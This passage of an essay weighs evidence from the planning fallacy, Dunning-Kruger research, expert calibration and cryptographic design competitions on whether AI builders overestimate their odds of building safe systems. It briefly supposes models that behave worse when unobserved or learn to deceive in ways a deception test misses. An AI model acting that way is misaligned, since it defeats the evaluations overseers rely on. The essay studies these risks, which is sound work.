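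Years of experience correlated only modestly with measured skill (0.28), and a quarter of the developers whom the companies classed as senior were in the lowest quarter for skill. Still, the juniors gave the lowest median time estimate, or tied for it, on three of the four larger tasks. For one of them, the juniors' median was 40 hours and the seniors' was 80.

There is some other evidence that experience helps. Jørgensen, in *Regression Models of Software Development Effort Estimation Accuracy and Bias*, looked at 49 tasks at one organization and found that developers' estimates were less accurate than project leaders'. Leaders may have seen more projects through to the end. They may also be less involved in the work, which makes the outside view easier to take.

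But people can do a job for years without learning how long it takes. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment at power stations. They also cite an experiment in which people planning a series of errands kept overestimating how much they could do, even after repeated feedback that they had failed. One possible reason is that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, experience will correct their forecasts only if someone recorded how long the earlier tasks took.

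### Experienced developers and AI tools

A randomized trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, showed that experienced people can badly misjudge their own work when part of it is new. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

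| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers knew their code very well, but fewer than half had used the trial's main AI tool before, so their experience was mostly of working without it. Even doing the tasks barely changed their minds, perhaps because each developer did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, and so could not compare the two directly.

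The machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, made less accurate forecasts than the developers, who knew less about AI in general but more about these particular projects. For AI safety, this is a small piece of evidence that expertise in machine learning doesn't guarantee a good forecast of how an AI system will perform in use. However, the trial measured speed rather than safety, and the experts were judging other people's work.

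The slowdown is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 percent for ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4 percent for 47 new ones. Both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back some tasks rather than risk having to work without AI. Developers in early 2025 were wrong about the tools they had, but they would probably have been right to predict that AI would soon speed them up.

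In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered the earlier gap between belief and measurement. If so, knowing about a past error made the staff more cautious, which it did not do for most of the students. But the survey did not measure anyone's output, so the staff may have gained less from the tools.

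### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for combining the two views, and later researchers developed it into what they call reference class forecasting. A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose results can help predict a new one. The forecaster takes five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find out how the cases in it turned out, including how widely the results varied.
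3. Make an estimate for the new project from its own details.
4. Judge how well estimates of that kind have predicted results in the past.
5. Move the estimate toward the average of the class, and move it further if such estimates have predicted badly.

The last step can be written as a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well such estimates have predicted results. Suppose a team expects to finish in 10 months, similar projects took 20 months on average, and r is 0.4. The corrected estimate is 20 + 0.4 × (10 − 20), or 16 months. If the team's estimates had no predictive value, r would be 0 and the team should forecast 20 months, even if its plan looks good.

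*The outside view*, Collins's online text on decision making, cites a 2012 study of private equity investments by Dan Lovallo and colleagues. Forecasts based on a whole class of past deals were better than forecasts based on a few deals the investor knew well. Buehler's fourth study also supports the method, since the students who connected their past to the present lost their optimistic bias. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the planning fallacy, whereas paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. AI companies racing to release a product are closer to people paid to finish quickly.

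The outside view requires a set of comparable past projects, and *Backward planning*, a paper on predicting completion times, says it is relatively rare for these to be easy to identify. In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky strongly recommends the outside view and tells readers to accept an answer that "sounds hideously long", but he recommends it for people doing something "broadly similar" to earlier projects.

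### Choosing a class for safe AI

Nobody has built the kind of AI system the claim is about, so a forecaster has to use a reference class of other projects. Several of the figures already mentioned could be used. Another comes from a newsletter by Percival about Flyvbjerg's data, which reports that 97 percent of nuclear power projects went over budget.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
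|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power projects | Staying within budget | 3% |
| Teams writing a new curriculum | Finishing at all | About 60% |
| Large IT projects | Staying within budget | About 60% |
| New dams | Surviving the first filling of the reservoir | 99.7% |

Anyone who wanted a particular answer could find a reference class to support it. The nuclear and dam figures are furthest apart mainly because they measure different things. Nuclear power plants nearly always cost more than planned, but that is not a measure of how often they have accidents.

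Large software projects resemble AI development in their materials and methods, and both have many parts that depend on one another. These projects are a good reference class for predicting whether a company will finish its safety work on time, but not whether the finished system will be safe, because a failed accounting system, for example, doesn't usually endanger anyone outside the company.

The first versions of hazardous technologies match the danger more closely. The dam figure covers a hazardous technology, but a mature one. Engineers who built dams in the twentieth century had learned from thousands of earlier dams, whereas the builders of the first highly capable AI system will have no earlier one to learn from. A forecaster would need to know how often the first dams, boilers or reactors failed, and would have to decide which technologies were hazardous enough to count. Leaving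 out technologies that people abandoned early would understate the failure rate.

Earlier AI safety methods are the closest match for the work itself, but how often they have succeeded depends on what counts as success. Training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests blocks many of those requests, yet people keep finding ways around it. Many methods have succeeded if the standard is making harm less common, but very few have if the standard is withstanding every attempt to defeat them. An optimist and a pessimist can use the same record and disagree only about which standard a highly capable system will have to meet.

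Step 4 of the procedure is a problem for both of them, because it requires knowing how well estimates of this kind have predicted results, and no one has a record of estimates about highly capable AI. The missing record is a reason to set r low, which gives a builder's own plan little weight and the class average a lot. But people can't agree on the class average. A forecaster can at least work through several classes and report the range, which here would be wide enough to rule out great confidence in either direction.

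### Late projects and failed projects

Most of this research measures time and money. It shows that people underestimate how long success will take, which is not direct evidence that they overestimate their chance of succeeding. The thesis students were late, but nearly all of them finished. Developers who need 60 hours for a job they expected to take 40 still deliver the software.

The textbook team is one of the few cases here with figures for both delay and failure. Its project took about four times as long as the members had estimated. They also hadn't considered that they might never finish, although two in five similar teams never did. One case isn't enough to tell how often the two errors occur together.

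Underestimating how long safety work takes can lead to an unsafe system when the release date is fixed. A company might allow twelve months to test an AI system and fix the problems it finds, when the work needs twenty. If the company can wait, the system will be late but safe. If it releases the system after twelve months because a rival is about to release one, eight months of work will be left. The planning fallacy would then have made the company overestimate its chance of releasing a safe system, even if it was right that every problem could be solved.

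Deadlines change what people do. In Buehler's second study, 62 students had an outside deadline for a school project. Only 39 percent finished by the date they had predicted, but 81 percent met the deadline. A student can't meet a deadline without producing the project, but a company can stop safety testing on any date and declare it complete, whether or not the tests have found the worst problems.

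Most late projects also get a second chance. When a software team misses a deadline, it learns that its plan was wrong and can ask for more time or money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that bad IT projects helped bankrupt two large companies, the retailer Kmart and the British firm Auto Windscreens, but other firms could still learn from their failures. Yudkowsky fears that the builders of highly capable AI will not get a second chance.

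## What novices and experts know about their own accuracy

A builder who gets no second chance has to spot mistakes before they cause a failure. Psychologists have tested how well people at different skill levels can do this. Their best-known finding is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst at a task overestimate their performance the most. The experiments support the claim about AI builders less than the popular version of the effect suggests.

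### The original experiments

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reported four studies of Cornell University students. In one, 65 students rated how funny thirty jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The other three tested logical reasoning, grammar, and the ability to solve logic puzzles about cards. The students estimated their percentile (someone at the 68th percentile has done better than 68 percent of the group) and, in three of the studies, their score. The table shows the results for the lowest-scoring quarter of students on each test.

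| Test | Actual percentile | Where they placed their own ability | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging jokes | 12th | 58th | | |
| Logical reasoning | 12th | 68th | 9.6 out of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 10th | 67th | 9.2 out of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 13th | 55th | 0.3 out of 10 | 5.5 |

Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people often need the same skill to do a task and to judge how well they did it. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and see nothing wrong when rereading the sentence.

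To test this, they invited the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of participants in the grammar study back to grade five classmates' tests. The grades the low scorers gave matched the real scores less closely (a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.66 for the high scorers). After seeing better answers than their own, the low scorers did not lower their estimates of themselves. The high scorers raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did.

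In the Cornell studies, the least skilled students rated themselves slightly lower than the most skilled did, whereas in the popular version of the effect the least skilled are the most confident. In the logic study, the lowest quarter placed their ability at the 68th percentile and the highest quarter at the 74th. In grammar, the figures were 67th and 72nd. The least skilled students overestimated themselves more only because their real results were so much worse.

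If AI builders behave like the Cornell students, a less informed team will estimate about the same chance of success as a well-informed one, or a slightly lower chance. It will still overestimate more, because its real chance is much lower. But picking the most hopeful teams would not in itself pick the least informed.

### How the same graph can appear without any difference in insight

Suppose that everyone in a class estimates their percentile by the same rule:

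estimate = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

The 0.2 means that people have only a vague idea of how they rank, so their estimates bunch together. The 65 means that the average person believes they are better than average. The rule gives these results:

| Quarter of the class | Average actual percentile | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
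| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

This looks very much like the Cornell data, even though everyone in the class has equal insight. The bunching is an example of regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is only loosely related to it.

Kruger and Dunning knew that regression would produce some of their pattern, but they argued that it could not explain all of it, because regression alone would make the highest quarter as wrong as the lowest. Regression alone does have that effect, since replacing the 65 with 50 gives errors of +30, +10, −10 and −30. But adding the general belief in being better than average makes the errors uneven again.

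Luck can also make people seem worse at judging their own ability than they are. Suppose two students would each typically score 10 out of 20 on a test, but one is unlucky and scores 7 while the other is lucky and scores 13. If both guess 10, the first looks overconfident and the second looks modest. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls the usual analysis "double dipping" because it uses the same test score both to rank people's ability and to measure how far off their estimates are.

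Patrick McKnight, a psychologist at George Mason University, used to teach the Dunning-Kruger effect as a warning to his students. According to an article from McGill University, he changed his mind after reproducing another researcher's statistical findings, and now thinks the effect comes from the way researchers measure it.

On difficult tasks, people tend to believe they are worse than average instead of better, as they did in Moore and Healy's quizzes. *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (Moore and Small, 2007) had reported the same reversal, so builders who think AI safety is very difficult might not share the optimism in this example.

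### Attempts to separate the explanations

Kruger and Dunning's better argument against regression came from the card puzzles. After the test, they gave half of the 140 students about ten minutes of training in solving them. They then asked everyone to look through their own answers and estimate their score again. Low scorers who had been trained cut their average estimate from 5.3 to 1.0. Low scorers who had spent the time on an unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression can't explain the difference, because nobody's score had changed.

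This experiment is the closest of these to the claim about AI. The low scorers got almost every puzzle wrong, which suggests that they were applying a mistaken rule rather than guessing. Likewise, a builder with a mistaken theory of what makes a system safe could check every part of a plan against that theory and find nothing wrong. The comparison is limited because the students could learn a method known to be correct, and nobody has such a method for highly capable AI.

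*Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Krueger and Mueller, 2002) was the first major challenge (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original paper). Krueger and Mueller repeated the basic experiment and found no evidence that differences in insight explained why low scorers made larger errors. When they removed either regression to the mean or the better-than-average tendency from the data, the errors were no longer lopsided. Kruger and Dunning reanalyzed their original data and replied that regression did not adequately explain the pattern.

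In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried a different approach with 929 people, who took an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence. If less able people have less insight into their own ability, their self-ratings should be more scattered than other people's, and the line relating ability to self-rating should bend. But the size of people's errors in rating themselves had almost no correlation with their intelligence (−0.05), and the line was straight.

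Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, thinks that the way Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the ratings produced this result. People had marked one of 25 boxes to show how they compared with others. The conversion turned box 20 into an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred reaches. Someone who marks box 20 more likely means that they are ahead of about 80 percent of people, which would be an IQ of about 112. The conversion therefore made intelligent people's errors look larger than they probably were. Hiller did not rerun the analysis, and he accepts that his reading of the boxes is an assumption.

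Other researchers have since used similar tests. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* found the effect when comparing quarters of the sample but not with the stricter methods. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* found no strong evidence of it in creative ability.

The largest test came from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, published in 2021. They gave the Cornell grammar and logical reasoning questions to about 3,500 people each. Their mathematical model, like Moore and Healy's, combines what a person expected with how the test seemed to go. It adds a probability, ε, that the person misjudges any single answer, so

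P(believes the answer is right) = (1 − ε) × P(it is right) + ε × P(it is wrong)

Suppose ε is 0.4 for everyone, so each person misjudges 40 percent of their answers. A person who gets 20 percent of the questions right will believe that 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 44 percent, are right. A person who gets 90 percent right will believe that 58 percent are. The weak performer overestimates their score and the strong one underestimates theirs, even though both are equally bad at checking their answers.

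Jansen and colleagues compared this version of the model with one in which ε is larger for people with lower scores, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires. The second version fitted better. In the grammar test, ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no correct answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. In the reasoning test, it fell from 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin, to 0.35.

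With so many participants, this was strong statistical evidence that low scorers are worse at spotting their mistakes. But the difference did little to explain people's estimates. The model reproduced most of the pattern when it assumed everyone was equally good at spotting their mistakes, and allowing ε to vary reduced its squared errors by only 1 to 2 percent.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, ranked 151 students and graduates on one set of puzzles and measured their errors on a second set, so that no score was used for both. Participants rated their confidence in their answer after each puzzle in the second set. As in earlier studies, the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most, but they were less confident than the strong performers. Weak and strong performers were about equally unsure of their wrong answers, and strong performers were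 much surer of their right ones. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that low scores, not poor insight, produced the overestimation pattern.

Jansen's and McIntosh's teams disagree about the cause of the effect, but both found that people who do badly have more trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Neither result shows that such people are more confident overall. Extreme cases seem uncommon. According to an article on Social Science Space, nearly 80 percent of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well and about 4 percent greatly underestimated it. That leaves roughly one in six who greatly overestimated it.

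Defenders of the effect point to evidence from outside the classroom. A reply in The Psychologist cites a 2021 study in which the people worst at telling real news from fake were largely unaware of this and were the most willing to share false stories. This is closer to the worry about AI than classroom evidence is, because the people who knew least were also the most ready to act.

### A little knowledge

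Kruger and Dunning pointed out that people overestimate themselves only if they know enough to think they can produce an answer. People who know nothing about a subject usually aren't confident about it. For example, hardly anyone who can't read Slovenian believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs.

Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, followed people as they learned to diagnose invented diseases from symptoms that were helpful but not fully reliable. Participants began cautiously, but after only a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble" and attribute it to theories that participants formed too eagerly from very little experience. When later cases conflicted with these theories, confidence levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, and then confidence began to rise again.

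The participants learned after every case whether they had been right, as Dunning and a co-author explain in Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022). Still, a few lucky successes can convince someone that a bad theory works.

Sanchez and Dunning saw a similar pattern in surveys about money. People's ratings of their own financial knowledge rose quickly in young adulthood, while their actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily throughout adulthood. These surveys compared people of different ages, so differences between generations could explain part of the pattern.

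A brief introduction to a subject can make people less accurate. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked people to diagnose illnesses from descriptions of symptoms. One group had no other information, another studied a sheet of common illnesses beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. According to Nebel, in *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*, the group that had only studied the sheet beforehand was the least accurate and the most overconfident. Its members also saw less need to ask for more information about the patient. Someone who has read one summary of the AI safety problem might be in a similar position. The third group doesn't represent experts, though, because it could consult the sheet.

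Surveys of the public suggest that overconfidence can last beyond the first stage of learning. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes towards science* (Lackner et al., 2023) examined four large surveys covering thirty years in Europe and the United States. It measured overconfidence by how often people answered a factual question wrongly when they could have said "don't know", rather than by asking them to rate themselves. People with an intermediate level of knowledge were the most overconfident. In a press release from LIP, a Portuguese physics laboratory, the researchers cautioned that the measure might not work outside scientific knowledge and that the study did not show what caused the pattern.

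In another survey, *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, Light and colleagues (2022) compared people's views on subjects where scientists largely agree. The strongest opponents of the scientific consensus knew the least and believed they knew the most. The two surveys may have measured different kinds of overconfidence, because Light and colleagues asked people how much they thought they knew and looked at people with strong opinions on particular disputes.

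Many AI builders would probably fall somewhere in the middle of a scale from novice to expert. An experienced machine learning engineer who has just begun to think about safety already has theories about how AI systems learn, and some evidence that those theories work. This doesn't show how much AI researchers know about safety, and nobody has measured where on the scale builders' overconfidence would peak.

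### Do experts know how accurate they are?

In a 1977 paper, *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people questions with two possible answers and had them choose one and state the probability that it was correct. People who did little better than chance were much too confident. Overconfidence shrank as people got more answers right, but those who got more than about 80 percent right tended to be underconfident.

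Knowledge therefore helped people judge their own accuracy up to a point, but how well they did so depended on how many of the questions they could answer correctly. An expert answering very hard questions can be wrong as often as a novice answering easy ones. If nearly everyone gets the hardest questions about AI safety wrong, safety experts may be overconfident about them too.

*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* found overconfidence at every stage of medical training, and medical students' confidence matched their accuracy least well. On ten cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, participants were 69 percent confident on average and diagnosed 63 percent correctly. Only four participants got all ten right, and two of them were still in training.

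Experts can also have more accurate beliefs than novices yet be just as overconfident. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv showed this in 2008 with information technology professionals and University of California, San Diego students. Both groups answered questions about the technology industry and the university, so each was expert on one subject and novice on the other. For each question, they gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the right figure.

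In the study, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than the novices' but were also narrower, so the two groups missed the true answer about equally often. Suppose the true figure is 100. A novice might answer "between 40 and 110", and an expert "between 88 and 98". The expert knows far more, but only the novice's range contains the answer. Both groups had wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident.

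A safety researcher could estimate the risk from AI much more accurately than a start-up founder and still be too sure of that estimate. This excess certainty, called overprecision, can make an expert too pessimistic as easily as too hopeful.

Feeling like an expert can also lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of which the researchers had invented, such as "annualized credit". The more people believed they knew about finance, the more familiar they claimed to be with the invented terms, even when their real knowledge was the same. In another experiment, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable. These people then claimed to know more nonexistent places than other participants did.

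These experiments show the effect of believing that one is an expert, which is different from being one. They are a reason to distrust surveys that ask AI developers whether they are familiar with a safety problem, because someone who has built successful AI systems may find a term familiar without being able to explain it.

The best-known study of expert forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than informed people forecasting outside their specialty, and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained events with one big theory did worse than those who combined several ideas and were readier to doubt themselves. The single-theory experts did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in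 their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away evidence that didn't fit their theory.

A builder who thinks good engineering always solves safety problems has one big theory, and so does a critic who thinks every sufficiently capable AI will turn against its makers. Either might be right, but Tetlock's results are a reason to be wary of their confidence.

### People who work with AI tools

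In the last two years, researchers have tested how well people judge their own work when an AI system does part of it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues ran two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, using logic questions like those in the American law school entrance test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarizes the results. In the first study, people who used an AI system scored about 3 points higher than would normally be expected, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Low scorers no longer overestimated more than high scorers did. One simple reason might be that the AI brought everyone's scores closer together.

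Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with greater AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it, judged their own performance less accurately. Those with more technical knowledge were more confident. This conflicts with the idea that learning about AI makes people more aware of their limits. But participants rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire, so the result may partly repeat Atir's finding about people who feel like experts. They also judged their answers to logic questions, not the safety of an AI system.

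Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of their work, even when an AI did much of it. In one experiment he reviews, with 301 people, longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which were right. In another, people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there when they no longer had the AI.

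Students can make the same mistake about what they have learned. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students, some of whom practised mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot. Those who used it did 48 percent better than other students during practice, but 17 percent worse in a later test without it. A second chatbot, designed to protect learning, largely prevented this harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that students who had practised with unrestricted AI access did not recognize this kind of decline.

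People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of tasks, but people given the choice used it for 47 percent. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort on these tasks, some of which were as simple as adding 27 and 56.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective use of AI weakens people's ability to monitor themselves, and says that quick, fluent answers encourage novices in particular to accept what they read without checking it. Koch, however, cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their own ability made the opposite error and ignored good advice from an AI system.

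Teaching may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that AI literacy lessons improved how students managed their use of AI in a science task. It cites an earlier study which found that a short lesson did not stop students from relying on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

These results are relevant to the proposal to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe. The people in charge would have to judge work they had not done, and the AI would probably explain it fluently and at length. If people respond like the participants in these experiments, the explanations could make them more confident that the work is sound without making them better at finding its mistakes.

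### When an expert's confidence deserves trust

Some experts judge their own accuracy very well. Jansen and colleagues mention weather forecasters as an example. Kahneman worked with Gary Klein, who had studied the successful intuitions of firefighters, to find out what separates such experts from the rest. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

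- The situation contains regular patterns that link what the expert can observe to what happens next.
- The expert has had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, in learning those patterns.

A weather forecaster who predicts rain tomorrow meets both conditions, because the atmosphere follows stable patterns and the forecaster finds out within a day whether the prediction was right. A political expert who predicts that a government will fall within ten years meets neither very well. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

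AI safety includes many kinds of judgment, and some come closer to meeting these conditions than others.

| Judgment | Are there regular patterns? | How soon does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| Will a new safeguard block known ways of getting dangerous answers from a chatbot? | Yes, though attackers keep changing their methods | Within hours or days |
| Does a model behave worse when it believes nobody is testing it? | Possibly, but they may change with each new model | Only if researchers catch it |
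| Will a system far more capable than its developers remain safe? | Nobody knows | None so far |

Researchers who spend years on the kind of problem in the first row can become skilled at it. The claim about builders mostly concerns the kind in the last row. How well practice on today's systems prepares researchers for that kind depends on whether weaker systems reveal the worst problems, and Yudkowsky doubts that they do.

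Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, and may not notice when they move from one to the other. A researcher who is usually right about which safeguards will work on today's chatbots could feel just as sure about safeguards for a much more capable system, with far less reason.

Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients himself by not washing his hands between them. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by training a model until it passes a test for deception. The model might have become honest, or it might have learned to deceive in ways the test misses. Either way, the developer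 would see a passing score and grow more confident.

Even accurate feedback helps only people who interpret it correctly. Kruger and Dunning pointed out that failures are harder to learn from than successes, because success requires many things to go right and a problem with any one of them can cause a failure. A developer whose model misbehaves can blame the training data, an unusual request or a bug. Someone who knows more about AI safety is more likely to recognize a known problem.

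Nobody has had any practice at predicting the final outcome, so that advantage does not extend to estimating its probability. A well-informed critic's knowledge is therefore a better reason to take their list of problems seriously than to trust the probability they give.

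## Why designers miss flaws in their own systems

Builders also estimate their chances of success by looking for flaws in what they have built. Finding none is a good reason to become more confident, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. A less informed builder is less able to judge that likelihood.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose a tester examines a design and finds nothing wrong. Let s be the probability, before the search, that the design was sound, and let d be the probability that the search would catch a flaw if the design had one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

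P(sound, given that the search found nothing) = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × (1 − d))

If a design is equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding nothing in a search that catches 90 percent of flaws raises the probability that the design is sound from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.91. Finding nothing in a search that catches only 20 percent raises it to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.56.

A weak tester who finds no flaws but believes the search was strong will estimate a 0.91 probability that the system has none, when the correct estimate is only 0.56. The tester can't discover this mistake from the result, because weak and strong searches look the same when they find nothing. A weak tester who knows the search was weak will correctly estimate 0.56.

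If Kruger and Dunning are right, people who are bad at finding flaws are often bad at avoiding them too. If only one in five of a team's designs is sound and its searches catch 20 percent of flaws, finding no flaws in a design raises the probability that it is sound from 0.20 to just 0.24.

Searching again for flaws helps only if the new search could catch what the old one missed. Suppose a designer starts with a probability of 0.50 that her system has no flaws. Ten independent searches that each catch 20 percent of flaws would together catch 89 percent, so if they all found nothing, they would justify raising that probability to 0.90. But one person who searches ten times tends to look in the same places. If four fifths of the possible flaws are of a kind that has never occurred to her, ten searches that find nothing justify a probability of only 0.56.

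### Schneier's law

Schneier's law in cryptography holds that anyone can design a security system that they can't break themselves. It is named after the security expert Bruce Schneier, who traced the general idea to Charles Babbage in a 2011 blog post, *Schneier's Law*. Babbage complained in 1864 that everyone with a little knowledge of codebreaking was convinced they could write an unbreakable cipher. Schneier makes the slightly different point that people create a cipher, fail to break it, and take their failure as evidence that nobody else can.

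Under Schneier's law, the best cryptographers, like amateurs, can design systems that they can't break themselves. But an expert's failure to break a system is better evidence that it is secure, because an expert is more likely to find a flaw if there is one. This is why Schneier asks people who show him a new system what other systems they have broken. A record of finding flaws in other people's work is one of the few ways to estimate how likely someone is to find flaws in their own.

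A reader replied to the post with a story from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised an encryption scheme that he thought would defeat even the best-funded intelligence agencies. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, and in one of them breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for an attack. A programmer can check that the right password opens an account without learning how many other ways there are to open it. Beta testers, the ordinary users who try out a product, sometimes stumble on a security flaw, but they aren't looking for one. Schneier overstated the point in *Security in the Real World* when he argued that no amount of beta testing will find a security flaw.

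Fixing each failure as it appears can also give designers false confidence. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagined an engineer whose first three bridges collapse after a day, three days and two weeks. The fourth has stood for a month. The engineer has learned to build a bridge that lasts a month, but has little reason to think it is safe to drive a truck over it.

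### How expert designs did in an open competition

Cryptography, unlike AI safety, has a record of how often designs fail. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 entries to a competition for encryption and digital signature methods that could withstand quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of them researchers had broken by November 2023. He counted a design as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, the cipher NIST had set as the minimum standard.

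| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Entries that survived the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Entries that NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

Some of these failures were narrow, and for 13 of the 33 Bernstein relied on estimates of how much computation an attack would take. Others were total, and one attack on a design called Edon-K recovered the secret in less than a minute.

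Some designs failed very late. Rainbow, a signature method, got through the first round, but in 2022 Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could work out a user's secret key in 53 hours on average. NIST advanced another design, SIKE, to a fourth round that year. A few weeks later, after SIKE had been open to public scrutiny for more than four years, researchers published an attack that broke it in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

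At most 36 of the 69 designs were sound, so s was at most 0.52. The first round caught 21 of the 33 designs now known to be flawed, so d was at most 0.64. By the formula, a design that survived that round had at most a 0.75 probability of being sound, even after more than a year of attacks by some of the world's best codebreakers. These figures are upper bounds because some of the unbroken designs may have flaws that nobody has found yet.

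NIST's choices did worse than the full set of survivors. Bernstein calculated that 28 survivors picked at random would have done this badly less than one time in a hundred. He suggested that NIST may have favored fast designs over secure ones, or that its choices attracted more attackers. His calculation assumes that designs fail independently, but four of the ten designs that failed used the same kind of mathematics and failed together. Bernstein is a critic of NIST, and he helped break several of the entries.

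Many of the entrants were leading cryptographers who knew that strangers would attack their work, and nearly half of the designs still failed. This is good evidence that experts miss flaws in their own systems, but weaker evidence that the entrants were overconfident, because they didn't state probabilities. A team that thought its design had an even chance of surviving might still have entered, since it had little to lose. The count also leaves out designs that their inventors broke and never submitted. The competition also had no comparison group of novices, so it can't show that people who know less do worse.

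NIST still relies on long public review. In May 2026, its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* announced the candidates left after another 18 months of evaluation.

### The security mindset

Yudkowsky applied these ideas to AI in two fictional dialogues that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional called Coral explains to a philanthropist called Amber why secure software is so hard to write. She describes three kinds of designer:

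- "Happy innocents" picture how their system will work and can't imagine how it might fail. When someone asks the inventor of a feeble cipher what could go wrong, he worries that the encryption is so strong that a user who loses the password will never recover the data.
- People with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block them. They expect someone to try to steal the file of passwords, so they encrypt it and hide the key.
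- People with a "security mindset" distrust their own assumptions. They don't want to depend on nobody reading the file, so they store only a scrambled form of each password, which the computer can check but can't turn back into the password.

Amber asks whether hiding more keys would make the file safer. Coral replies that an attacker who can find two keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and so can find all seven. The five cooling systems at Browns Ferry had the same weakness, and a single cause disabled them all.

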